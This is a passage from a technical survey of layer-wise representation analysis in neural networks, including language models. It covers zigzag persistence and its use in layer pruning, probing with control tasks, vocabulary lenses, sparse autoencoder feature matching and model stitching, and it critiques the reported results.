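| Bar 2 | present | present | absent |
| Bar 3 | absent | present | present |
| Bar 4 | absent | present | absent |

The number of bars that last throughout equals the number of pieces left with both layers' links combined. Here the four links join all the words into one piece, so one bar lasts throughout. Layers A and B each have two pieces, so A's other bar must end before B, and B's other bar must begin after A. The fourth bar exists only in the intersection and drops out when the bars are converted to layer numbers.

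Bar 1 lasts because each layer has at least one piece, which is true of any two layers. It doesn't stand for any group of words, since neither pair from layer A survives in layer B.

Loops can be just as uninformative. With k = 2, both layers link the four words in the same rectangle, so one loop lasts from A to B even though each word's nearest neighbor changes from a word with a similar spelling to one with a similar meaning. With k = 3, every word links to every other, so triangles fill the rectangle and neither layer has a loop.

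### Two summaries of the bars

Running hundreds of prompts through a 32-layer model produces too many bars to inspect one by one. Gardinazzi and colleagues therefore summarise the bars with two descriptors, which they compute separately for pieces, loops and higher-dimensional holes.

Births' relative frequency is the share of all features that first appear at layer l:

B(l) = births at l / total births over all layers

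Inter-layer persistence starts from the share of the features alive at layer l that are also alive at layer m and at every layer in between:

S(l, m) = features alive from l to m / features alive at l

A weighted average over all the other layers then gives one value per layer:

S̄(l) = Σₘ |l − m|^α S(l, m) / Σₘ |l − m|^α

The exponent α sets how much weight distant layers have in the average. Suppose that 80 per cent of a layer's loops survive to a layer one step away and 10 per cent survive to a layer ten steps away. With α = 0 these two layers have equal weight, and the average over them is 0.45. With α = 1 the distant layer has ten times the weight of the nearby one, and the average falls to 0.16. With α = −1 the weights are reversed, and the average is 0.74. Raising α therefore shifts the emphasis from short-lived features to long-lived ones.

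In the four-word example with k = 1, three bars remain after the conversion. Two begin at A and one begins at B, so B(A) is 2/3 and B(B) is 1/3. One of A's two pieces survives to B, so S(A, B) is 1/2.

### Four phases, or three

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. They split each of four datasets into 16 subsets of 500 prompts, set k to 4 and focused on loops, the one-dimensional holes. The subsets show how much the curves vary with the choice of prompts, but not how much they would change if someone trained the same model again.

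The paper divides the processing of prompts into four phases.

| Phase | Evidence from the loops | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Many loops appear and soon vanish | Prompts rapidly change their relative positions |
| Middle layers | Loops last longer, and inter-layer persistence is high | Relations among prompts are stable |
| Transition | Persistence gives way to renewed change | The model refines those relations |
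| Last layers | New loops replace old ones | Prompts rearrange before the output |

The transition is the least certain of the four phases. In *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) apply the same two descriptors to film reviews processed by Llama 3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4, and describe only three phases: rapid early change, a stable middle and a reorganisation before the output. The earlier paper used different models, but the simplest explanation for the different number of phases is that the boundaries between them are a matter of judgement.

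The averaging also gives higher scores to layers in the middle of the network. If exactly 90 per cent of loops survived every step in a 32-layer model, S(l, m) would be 0.9 to the power |l − m|. With α = 0, the average would be 0.47 for layer 16 but only 0.28 for layers 1 and 32, because they are further from the other layers on average. Some of the stability in the middle would therefore appear even if depth made no difference. A fairer comparison would fix the distance, for example by measuring what share of each layer's loops survive the next three layers.

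A topological feature that appears near the end of the network can't last long because few layers remain. A loop that first appears at layer 30, for example, can last at most three layers, however stable it is. The relative frequency of new features is better evidence for a rearrangement in the last layers because the end of the network doesn't limit it in the same way.

### Removing the persistent layers

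If loops persist through a stretch of layers, those layers hardly change which prompts are neighbours, and the model might not need all of them. To test this, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed the layers inside a sliding window and measured benchmark performance at each window position. Removing layers reduced performance less where inter-layer persistence was high. The 2026 follow-up found the same trend on MMLU, although OSS-20B was more sensitive to losing layers than the other two models.

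This supports a broad division between depths where layers can be removed and depths where they are essential. It is weaker evidence that loops can be used to identify which layers can be removed, because any measure that starts low, rises later and ends low would follow the same pattern.

Gardinazzi and colleagues then used the descriptor to choose which layers to delete when pruning a model to make it smaller. Their rule removes the block of layers whose inter-layer persistence is within 10 per cent of the maximum. They compared it with existing methods, including one that removes layers across which the angle between vectors changes least.

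Llama 2 scored 37.38 per cent on MMLU after pruning by persistence, compared with 43.95 per cent after pruning by a competing method. Mistral scored higher with persistence, at 53.17 per cent compared with 38.20. Random guessing would give 25 per cent. MMLU has thousands of questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain gaps this large.

Where the methods chose different blocks, the blocks were only one layer apart, so each method kept one layer that the other deleted, and all the other deletions were the same. A 15-point difference for Mistral therefore resulted from which of two layers remained. Inter-layer persistence is poorly suited to making that choice because it averages over the whole network and changes gradually from one layer to the next. The descriptor finds a reasonable region to prune, as the competing methods do, but one large gain and one substantial loss don't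 show that it picks better layers within that region.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more consistent gains in *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, where they prune models that process text together with images or video. Each point is a token from a single input rather than a separate prompt, so a loop describes how that input's tokens are arranged. They report that at 50 per cent sparsity, LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.6 per cent of its original performance with their method and 90.9 per cent with TAMP, the best competing method. For VideoLLaMA2 at 60 per cent sparsity, the figures were 96.7 and 95.0 per cent.

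Their most relevant experiment adds the parts of the method one at a time.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, performance retained (%) | VideoLLaMA2, performance retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform pruning | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| With topology scored layer by layer | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| With features followed across layers | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| Full method | 91.6 | 96.7 |

Following features across layers helped more than scoring each layer's topology separately, as one would hope if zigzag persistence adds something. But the full method's reported average may be wrong. Dividing each of LLaVA-NeXT's seven benchmark scores by the unpruned model's score gives a mean of 94.7 per cent, not the reported 91.6, while the same calculation for TAMP gives the reported 90.9. If this is an error, it understates the method's lead, but it makes the smaller differences in the table hard to trust.

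Zheng and colleagues found that pruning worked best with k = 15 and α = 1, whereas Gardinazzi and colleagues used k = 4. The choice of tokens mattered less, since 90.6 per cent of the pruned layers stayed the same when Zheng and colleagues built the graphs from a random quarter of the visual tokens.

### What a persistent loop can mean

Some loops have an obvious meaning. In a toy example, Gardinazzi and colleagues use prompts that ask which month is four months after a given one. Months follow a cycle, so we would expect a ring, as with the striped patterns of Lin and Kriegeskorte. We have no such expectation for film reviews, and a loop of reviews may have no identifiable meaning.

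The inputs that form a loop can also change while its bar continues. Suppose a loop runs through prompts a, b, c and d, and prompt e forms a filled triangle with a and b. If the direct link between a and b then disappears, the loop survives by passing through e. After enough detours, the loop may contain none of its original prompts. Without a detour, losing a single link ends the loop even though every other link remains. A long bar is therefore evidence of continuity in the shape of the neighbour graph, but showing that a particular relation persists requires a separate check of the prompts involved.

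*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) provides a useful test because the true shape of the data was known. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts labels for new rows of a table from labelled rows in its input. Hu and Ghelichi gave it points from circles, linked rings, a knot and other shapes, none with more than two independent loops that should persist. With k = 4 and 300 rows to predict, they counted an average of 643 loops across the layers for the easiest third of the tables and 1,014 for the hardest third.

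Most of these loops must come from the graph or from the model's rearrangement of the points. The Swiss roll is a rolled-up sheet without loops, yet it produced more of them as noise increased. The loops' total persistence correlated with the model's error at 0.43 for the Swiss roll, 0.83 for linked rings and −0.47 for the knot. Loop counts can therefore help predict when a model fails, even when they don't reflect the shape of the data.

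Neighbour graphs produce many loops. Linking each of N points to k neighbours creates at most kN links. Connecting all the points takes N − 1 links, and each further link adds a loop, though filling in triangles removes some of them. There can therefore be up to about (k − 1)N loops, or 1,500 for 500 prompts with k = 4.

Gardinazzi and colleagues chose k = 4 because it gave the most loops. Some choice of k is necessary, since very small values give few loops and very large ones fill nearly all of them. But maximising the number of loops only gives a large sample to average over, and doesn't guarantee that more of them are meaningful. A k that preserved loops known in advance, such as the ring of months, would be easier to defend.

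The number of points can reverse a trend. For a noisy circle in TabPFN, the total persistence of long-lived loops rose with difficulty when there were 300 points (a correlation of 0.79) and fell when there were 5,000 (−0.87). With few points, harder data mainly added loops, but with many, the graph was already close to its limit and harder data mainly shortened the loops' lifetimes. The language-model analysis used subsets of 500 prompts, which is near the small end of this range, so it is worth repeating with several thousand.

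The results may also depend on using the last token's vector to represent each prompt. In the models studied, this token can draw on the whole prompt through attention, but its vector starts as little more than the token's own embedding. If many reviews end in a full stop, their points almost coincide at the input and separate only as attention brings in the earlier words, which may explain part of the rapid early change. In the final layers, the model uses this vector to predict the next token, so the final rearrangement may reflect preparation for that prediction rather than a change in how the model represents the prompt's content. Averaging over all tokens, or choosing prompts that end in the same word, would help distinguish these explanations.

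### What the architecture produces by itself

Gardinazzi and colleagues run a test with shuffled prompts, which changes the input but keeps the trained weights. They don't test an untrained network, which would show what the architecture does before training.

Such a network would probably show some of the phases. If the layers' contributions to the residual stream all have the same length and point in unrelated directions, the stream's length after l layers grows roughly as √l, and the next contribution is about 1/√l as long as the stream. That ratio is 0.5 after 4 layers, 0.25 after 16 and 0.18 after 30. The neighbours would therefore change rapidly in the early layers and then stabilise, even without training. A reorganisation just before the output would not follow from this argument, so it is the phase most likely to depend on what the model has learned.

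The closest available evidence comes from *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2026), which uses a measure of topological complexity called perforation to study GPT-type models across layers and during training. The paper also compares these models with gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads text through a running state, and finds more topological complexity in the recurrent networks. This suggests that architecture affects topology, but it doesn't show how much of the zigzag pattern architecture alone would produce.

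*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) followed four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning. Most of the topological change came in a brief peak very early on, and the shape then settled quickly. Persistence across the layers of a finished model does not show this history. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) proposes using zigzag persistence across training checkpoints, where relations can also disappear and return.

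Zigzag persistence can also follow a single input. *HalluZig* (2026) builds a graph from the attention weights in each layer and uses the resulting bars to detect hallucinations (false statements generated by a language model). It relies on the stability of barcodes, but nearest-neighbour graphs have no comparable guarantee when activations change slightly. If a prompt's fourth and fifth neighbours are almost equally far away, a tiny change in activations can swap them, remove a link and split a long bar in two.

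A practical check is to report the neighbourhood overlap between adjacent layers alongside the zigzag curves. One could then randomly rewire each layer's graph, keeping the number of links and the overlap with the previous layer fixed, and recompute the bars. If the rewired graphs showed the same phases, the overlap would be enough to explain them. Loops that lasted longer in the original graphs than in the rewired ones would be worth examining prompt by prompt.

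## Locating named content: probes, vocabulary readouts and learned features

A long-lived loop shows that some relation among inputs lasted through several layers, and a low CKA shows that some relation changed, but neither shows which relation. Probes, vocabulary readouts and sparse autoencoders identify content more directly. A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a word is a noun. A vocabulary readout turns the vector at an intermediate layer into a list of words from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of learned features, and researchers work out what each feature responds to.

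### Probe accuracy over depth

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer k of a trained network:

p = softmax(Whₖ + b)

Here hₖ is the layer's activation vector for one input, W has one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, which is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher measures the classifier's accuracy on new inputs and repeats the procedure for every layer, which gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

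Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the ImageNet categories. They reduced each channel to one number per image because the full activations would have made the probes enormous.

| Recording point | Numbers per image | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| After block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| After block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

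Probes on deeper layers had more inputs, which may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because the error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels each and barely changed at the first two increases in width.

The error falls because a linear classifier can more easily use the information in later layers, not because those layers contain more information about the category. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

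Even random, untrained layers can make a property easier for a probe to read. In a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across such layers. A rise in probe accuracy across layers is therefore evidence of learning only if it is larger than the rise in an untrained network of the same design.

### Decodable and organised

A property is decodable from a layer if a stated kind of readout can recover it. A layer is organised by a property if inputs that lie near one another in that layer usually share the property. In the four-word example, a linear probe can recover category perfectly from both layers, but only B is organised by category.

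The reverse can also happen. Suppose each of the four words in layer A became a tight cluster of 50 sentences, and the labels grouped "cat" with "bus" and "car" with "bug". Nearly every sentence's neighbours would share its label, but no straight line could classify more than three of the four clusters correctly.

When there is noise, probe accuracy does depend on the size of the gap between classes. If random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 were added to every number in the example, the probe would be right 84 per cent of the time in A, where the gap is 1, and 99.9 per cent of the time in B, where it is 3. Accuracy can't rise much further, so it would barely change if a later layer widened the gap to 10.

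This helps explain why studies can find categories emerging at quite different depths. The probe error in ResNet-50 fell gradually from the first blocks, whereas Doimo and colleagues found that few neighbours in ResNet152 shared a category until layer 142. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but probe error can fall gradually even if neighbours change late.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

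A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels if the layer is wide enough for the number of inputs. In two dimensions, a line can divide the four words by category or by spelling, but it can't separate "cat" and "bus" from "car" and "bug". In three dimensions, a flat boundary can make all three divisions unless the points happen to lie in one plane. Similarly, a probe can generally fit any two-way labelling of 500 sentences in a layer of 768 units, so its accuracy on the training inputs is not evidence that the layer encodes the labelled property.

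Testing on new sentences doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same words recur in them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb". Such a probe would tag most new occurrences of "walk" correctly without using anything the network has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

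Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this.

1. Give every distinct word a random tag and use the same tag wherever the word occurs.
2. Train a probe of the same design to predict these random tags.
3. Subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For example, a probe with 97 per cent accuracy on real tags and 92 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its accuracy may come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that, in tagging parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They also found that two layers of ELMo, an early language model, differed only slightly in accuracy but considerably in selectivity.

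*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a problem with control tasks. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in a control task. The best strategy for a control task is therefore to simply memorise each word's tag, so control tasks are an odd baseline for tasks that require context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe. When the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so it also depends on the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, especially when comparing layers. An early layer that keeps each word's identity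 clear makes random tags easy to learn, which lowers selectivity. Selectivity could then rise with depth just because word identity fades, even if the real tags are no easier to read.

A better control removes only the relation being studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from the hidden states of two language models. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels within each position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which questions were labelled as successes. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must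 have used something besides position.

Description length, which Voita and Titov proposed for probes in 2020, also takes into account how many examples a probe needs. Imagine sending someone the labels for a list of inputs whose activations they already have. The sender divides the labels into blocks, sends the first without compression, and uses a probe trained on the blocks already sent to compress the next:

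length = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

There are K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on blocks 1 to i assigns to the correct labels in the next block. Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two classes. If a probe on layer A guesses at random for the first 100 examples and then gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the labels take about 113 bits to encode. If a probe on layer B guesses at random for the first 500 examples before reaching the same probability, they take about 507 bits. Both probes have the same final accuracy, but the property is much easier to extract from layer A.

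### The order of tasks in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports the best-known probing result across layers. Traditional language software analysed text in stages, from parts of speech to grammatical structure and then to meaning. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They kept BERT's weights frozen so that training the probes couldn't change its representations.

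Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, so they gave each probe a weighted mixture of all layers up to a certain depth. The gain from adding layer l and the resulting "expected layer" are

Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l − 1)

expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

where both sums start at layer 1. If a probe scores 60 on the embeddings alone, then 80, 85 and 90 as three layers are added, the gains are 20, 5 and 5. The expected layer is (20 + 10 + 15)/30 = 1.5.

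In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was mostly spread over the whole network.

The order is an average, and individual sentences often depart from it. In a sentence where a player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. They labelled it correctly as an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified it as the thing being "smoked".

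The depth also depends on the measure. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but a single probe that could draw on the whole network gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to simple cues that are enough for easy cases. For instance, the embeddings alone gave the correct part of speech 89 per cent of the time.

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced these results but disputed the interpretation. BERT tends to resolve tasks later when they require connecting words that are far apart. The paper calls the distance between the words involved in a prediction its context length.

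Suppose BERT resolves grammatical links at layer 3 when the context is short and layer 6 when it is long, and resolves names at layer 4 when the context is short and layer 7 when it is long. It resolves links before names at either length. But if the test data contain only links with long contexts and names with short ones, BERT will seem to resolve links later, at layer 6 compared with layer 4 for names.

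Slobodkin and colleagues found such a reversal for these two tasks. Grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names at every range of context lengths. But the order switched when they compared links spanning at least nine words with names that had a context length of three to five. They could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks by changing the mix of lengths.

Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the nature of the task still limits the resulting order. But the published order describes BERT on particular test sets and doesn't establish that BERT processes grammar before meaning. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend reporting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, which makes the comparison much fairer.

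### Reading a layer in the model's own words

A language model produces its prediction by normalising the last layer's vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabulary readouts apply this final step to an earlier layer. They differ in how they first translate the earlier vector hₗ:

- **Logit lens:** softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))
- **Tuned lens:** softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))
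- **Jacobian lens:** softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The logit lens uses no translation. The tuned lens fits a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. Its matrix is an average of derivatives:

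Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂hₗ(t)

The derivative describes how a small change in the vector at layer l and token t would change the final vector at the same or a later token t′. Averaging this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts gives the typical effect of each direction across contexts.

The logit lens often misreads early layers because later layers may represent the same content in a different direction. In the four-word example, suppose the network's last step is built for layer B and labels a word "vehicle" when its second number is above 1.5. Applied to layer A, the same rule labels "bug" and "bus" as vehicles and "cat" and "car" as animals. These labels follow the words' spelling, even though their categories can be decoded perfectly from A. Moving A's first number into second place and multiplying it by 3 would correct the readout.

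The last few layers change the residual stream so little that no translation is needed, and the logit lens and Jacobian lens agree closely there. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens gives interpretable words at depths where the logit lens doesn't, although Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens quite useful.

The tuned lens has a different weakness, which is that its fitted map can learn to predict the final answer from anything in the early layer that correlates with it. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the lens then tends to show the final output while the model is still computing intermediate steps. When an answer appears early in the tuned lens, the lens may have predicted it from such correlations before the model computed it.

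### When concepts and predictions form

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered depth from 0 to 100. Abstract content appeared in the Jacobian lens from about 38 to 92, though neither boundary is precise because the recorded layers are about four units apart. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token.

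One of their examples shows several steps within this range. They asked the model to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the readout included "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and later "seven". In the last layers it changed to "edly", the rest of the word. A probe trained only to detect the answer would have missed the intermediate nine.

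Several statistics changed near the same boundaries:

- The readout's match with the model's actual next token was close to zero in most early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the final few layers.
- The same word stayed at the top of the readout across neighbouring tokens in the middle layers, but much less at either end.
- CKA showed one block of similar layers in roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a short final one.

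The rows in this CKA comparison are the lens's vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary, so the result shows how the readout changes over depth. An ordinary comparison of representations would show how the model arranges a set of inputs. Gurnee and colleagues note that skipping layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

All these statistics depend on the Jacobian lens, so the lack of readable content before 38 could be a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use it. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38 on, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is good evidence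 that something changes at that depth, but the test covered only 16 pairs of countries and doesn't show that earlier layers lack abstract concepts.

A concept can also influence the output without appearing in the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. Asking the model when the events took place made the word appear. The lens therefore finds only the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. It is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens.

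Whole-layer comparisons could easily miss this content, because the part of the activations that the lens captures never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond chance. In the four-word example, deleting a column with that share of the variance barely lowered CKA, so a concept could appear or disappear in the lens without visibly changing a CKA heatmap.

### Following learned features between layers

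Neither probes nor vocabulary readouts can find content that nobody thought to label and that has no single word. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find such content. An SAE rewrites a layer's vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

h ≈ b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The activation function σ sets most of the values fᵢ to zero. Each remaining value measures how strongly a feature is active, and the decoder vector dᵢ gives the feature's direction. For example, each SAE in one widely used set for GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, or have a language model write the explanation.

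Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 17 at layer 5 has no connection with feature 17 at layer 6. They can match features across layers by comparing decoder vectors, but this works only if the content keeps the same direction in the residual stream from one layer to the next.

Another way is to check whether two features are active on the same text. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the other dictionary. They compared small one-layer models before and after fine-tuning, but the same rule would work between layers. A feature for variable assignment in code persisted in all their models. They counted a feature for exception handling in Python as having disappeared, because its closest match after training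 on another programming language correlated with it at only 0.41.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched features across layers by the direction of their decoder vectors. They scored each match by how many standard deviations its similarity was above that of random pairs. They also compared the written explanations of the matched features to test whether features that kept their direction also kept their meaning.

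| Model | Explanation similarity, high persistence | Explanation similarity, low persistence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.682 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.61 | 0.32 |

High persistence here means more than 50 standard deviations above random, and low persistence means fewer than 5. The difference is large in GPT-2 and clear in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. But when Cho and colleagues inspected the highly persistent pairs, most were single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. Typical examples were the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott".

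Features for names are the easiest to match across layers. The residual stream carries the embedding of "Cruz" forward, so a feature for that word can persist without further processing, and its explanation is likely to mention the word at both layers. Explanations of broader features are vaguer, and two explanations of the same feature may use different words, which would lower the similarity score. The result supports matching by direction for features that represent specific words, but it is much weaker evidence for features that represent abstract concepts.

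The number of matches also depends on the threshold. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.3, 86.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2's first layer had no close match in the second. This fits the idea that the first layer mostly represents single words and later layers represent words in context. But Cho and colleagues describe 0.3 as three times the average for random pairs, which puts that average near 0.1. If similarities between unrelated features vary around 0.1 as much as those between random directions vary around zero, the best of 24,576 candidates could reach about 0.25 by chance. A feature that barely passes the threshold may therefore have a match only because the dictionary is so large.

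### Training one dictionary for several layers

Using a shared dictionary avoids the need to match features between layers afterwards. Lawson and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer. Each feature has the same direction throughout the network, and researchers can see at which layers it is active for a given token. A feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, even though the stream preserves earlier content, and that layer varied from token to token.

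Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, share the activation instead of the direction. A crosscoder reads several layers at once, computes a single value fᵢ for each feature, and reconstructs every layer l with its own decoder vectors:

hₗ ≈ bₗ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,ₗ

The length of dᵢ,ₗ shows how much feature i contributes at layer l. A feature with long vectors from layer 8 to layer 15 and near-zero vectors elsewhere would emerge at layer 8 and persist until layer 15.

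| Method | Direction of a feature | Activation on one input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched later | Can change between layers | Can change between layers | Depends on the matching rule |
| One SAE for all layers | Fixed | Can change between layers | Misses content that changes direction |
| Crosscoder | Can change between layers | One value for all layers | Cannot show that timing varies between inputs |

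These restrictions can produce opposite descriptions of the same network. If the direction representing a concept rotates between layers 8 and 9, a shared SAE may show one feature disappearing and another emerging, while a crosscoder may show one feature persisting. If a concept forms at layer 5 for easy sentences and at layer 12 for hard ones, a crosscoder either splits it into two features or assigns it an average pattern. The shared SAE is therefore better for studying when a concept forms on a single input.

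### How far the dictionary determines the result

Two sets of SAEs trained on the same layers can show different patterns across depth. Cho and colleagues counted single-token features in Gemma-2-2B with both GemmaScope and a community set of SAEs that uses a different activation function, BatchTopK.

| Layer | GemmaScope (% of features) | BatchTopK (% of features) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
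| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Between layers 0 and 1, the share nearly doubles in one set and falls by three quarters in the other. Both sets use the same language model and the same rule for finding the features, so neither change can be due to the model alone. The dictionaries also differ in size and training data. Size alone can change the share. In GPT-2 Small, the share of single-token features rose from 0.8 to 1.48 per cent as the dictionary grew from 4 to 32 times the width of the layer.

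Even with the same dictionaries, which model's features seem more stable across layers can depend on the summary measure. After the first few layers, Cho and colleagues found close matches for over 95 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's features from one layer to the next, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for GPT-2 Small. But when they compared the main directions spanned by all the decoder vectors, adjacent layers were much more similar in GPT-2 (above 0.9) than in Gemma (about 0.5).

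Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so some features will fail to match between two layers for reasons unrelated to depth. The natural baseline is to train two SAEs on one layer from different random starting weights and match their features by the same rule. If only 70 per cent match within that layer, a match rate of 65 per cent with the next layer is hardly evidence of change, but a rate of 20 per cent is. If a feature has no match, training probes for its supposed meaning on both layers can help show whether the content disappeared or the other SAE just didn't learn a feature for it.

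## Testing whether measured differences affect what the network does

Layers A and B of the four-word example have a CKA of 0.22, yet a linear map turns A into B exactly. If the next layer begins with a weighted sum, its weights can incorporate this map and leave the output unchanged. A low similarity score therefore doesn't show that the difference affects the output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the computation and measuring how the output changes.

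### Same function, different activations

In a two-layer network without activation functions, the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix G,

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations change to GW₁x, so the distances between the activations for different inputs can be quite different, but the output stays the same for every x. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden layers, with a CKA of 1, but different outputs.

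In a 2025 analysis of this freedom in linear networks, Braun, Grant and Saxe found that neither good performance on new inputs nor tolerance of noisy inputs requires the hidden layer to reflect the task, but tolerance of noise in the weights does restrict the hidden layer. One reason, suggested by the formula, is that if G shrinks a direction a hundredfold, G⁻¹ enlarges it a hundredfold, along with any error in the weights that produced it.

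A small change δ in a layer's activations changes the network's output by about Jδ, where J is the derivative of the output with respect to that layer. If J is (10, 0.1), a change of 0.1 in the first coordinate moves the output by 1, while a change of 5 in the second moves it by only 0.5. Similarity measures depend on the sizes of the activation changes, here 0.1 and 5, but not on J.

Training can also give some features more variance than their role in the task suggests. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained to compute several features represented the simpler or earlier-learned ones more strongly, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well. CKA on such a layer would mostly reflect the simple features.

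### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. The researcher runs an input through the front of network 1, applies a small map S, and passes the result to the back of network 2:

F(x) = back₂(S(front₁(x)))

Both networks stay frozen. Csiszárik and colleagues used a linear map plus a shift and fitted it in two ways. Least squares makes the mapped activations as close as possible to network 2's. Task training instead adjusts the map to make the stitched network's outputs match network 2's.

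In one study, researchers stitched together pairs of convolutional networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. When they trained the linear map between the networks on the task, the stitched ResNet-20 networks nearly matched the accuracy of network 2 at most layers. The worst result, from a stitch after the first convolution, was still 80 per cent of network 2's accuracy. Fitting the map by least squares gave worse accuracy and failed completely at several layers, even though this method finds the linear map that brings the activations closest together. In a ten-layer network, training the least-squares map further on the task improved the outputs while CKA fell.

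In a further experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues lowered CKA on purpose. They stitched a ResNet to itself using a map that initially changed nothing, then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving the network's outputs. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitched pairs of separately trained ResNets, but accuracy hardly changed. The experiment proves that such a map exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

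They also limited S to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps fitted to the task kept more accuracy than maps that preserved as much variance as possible, so the directions with the most variance weren't always the most useful.

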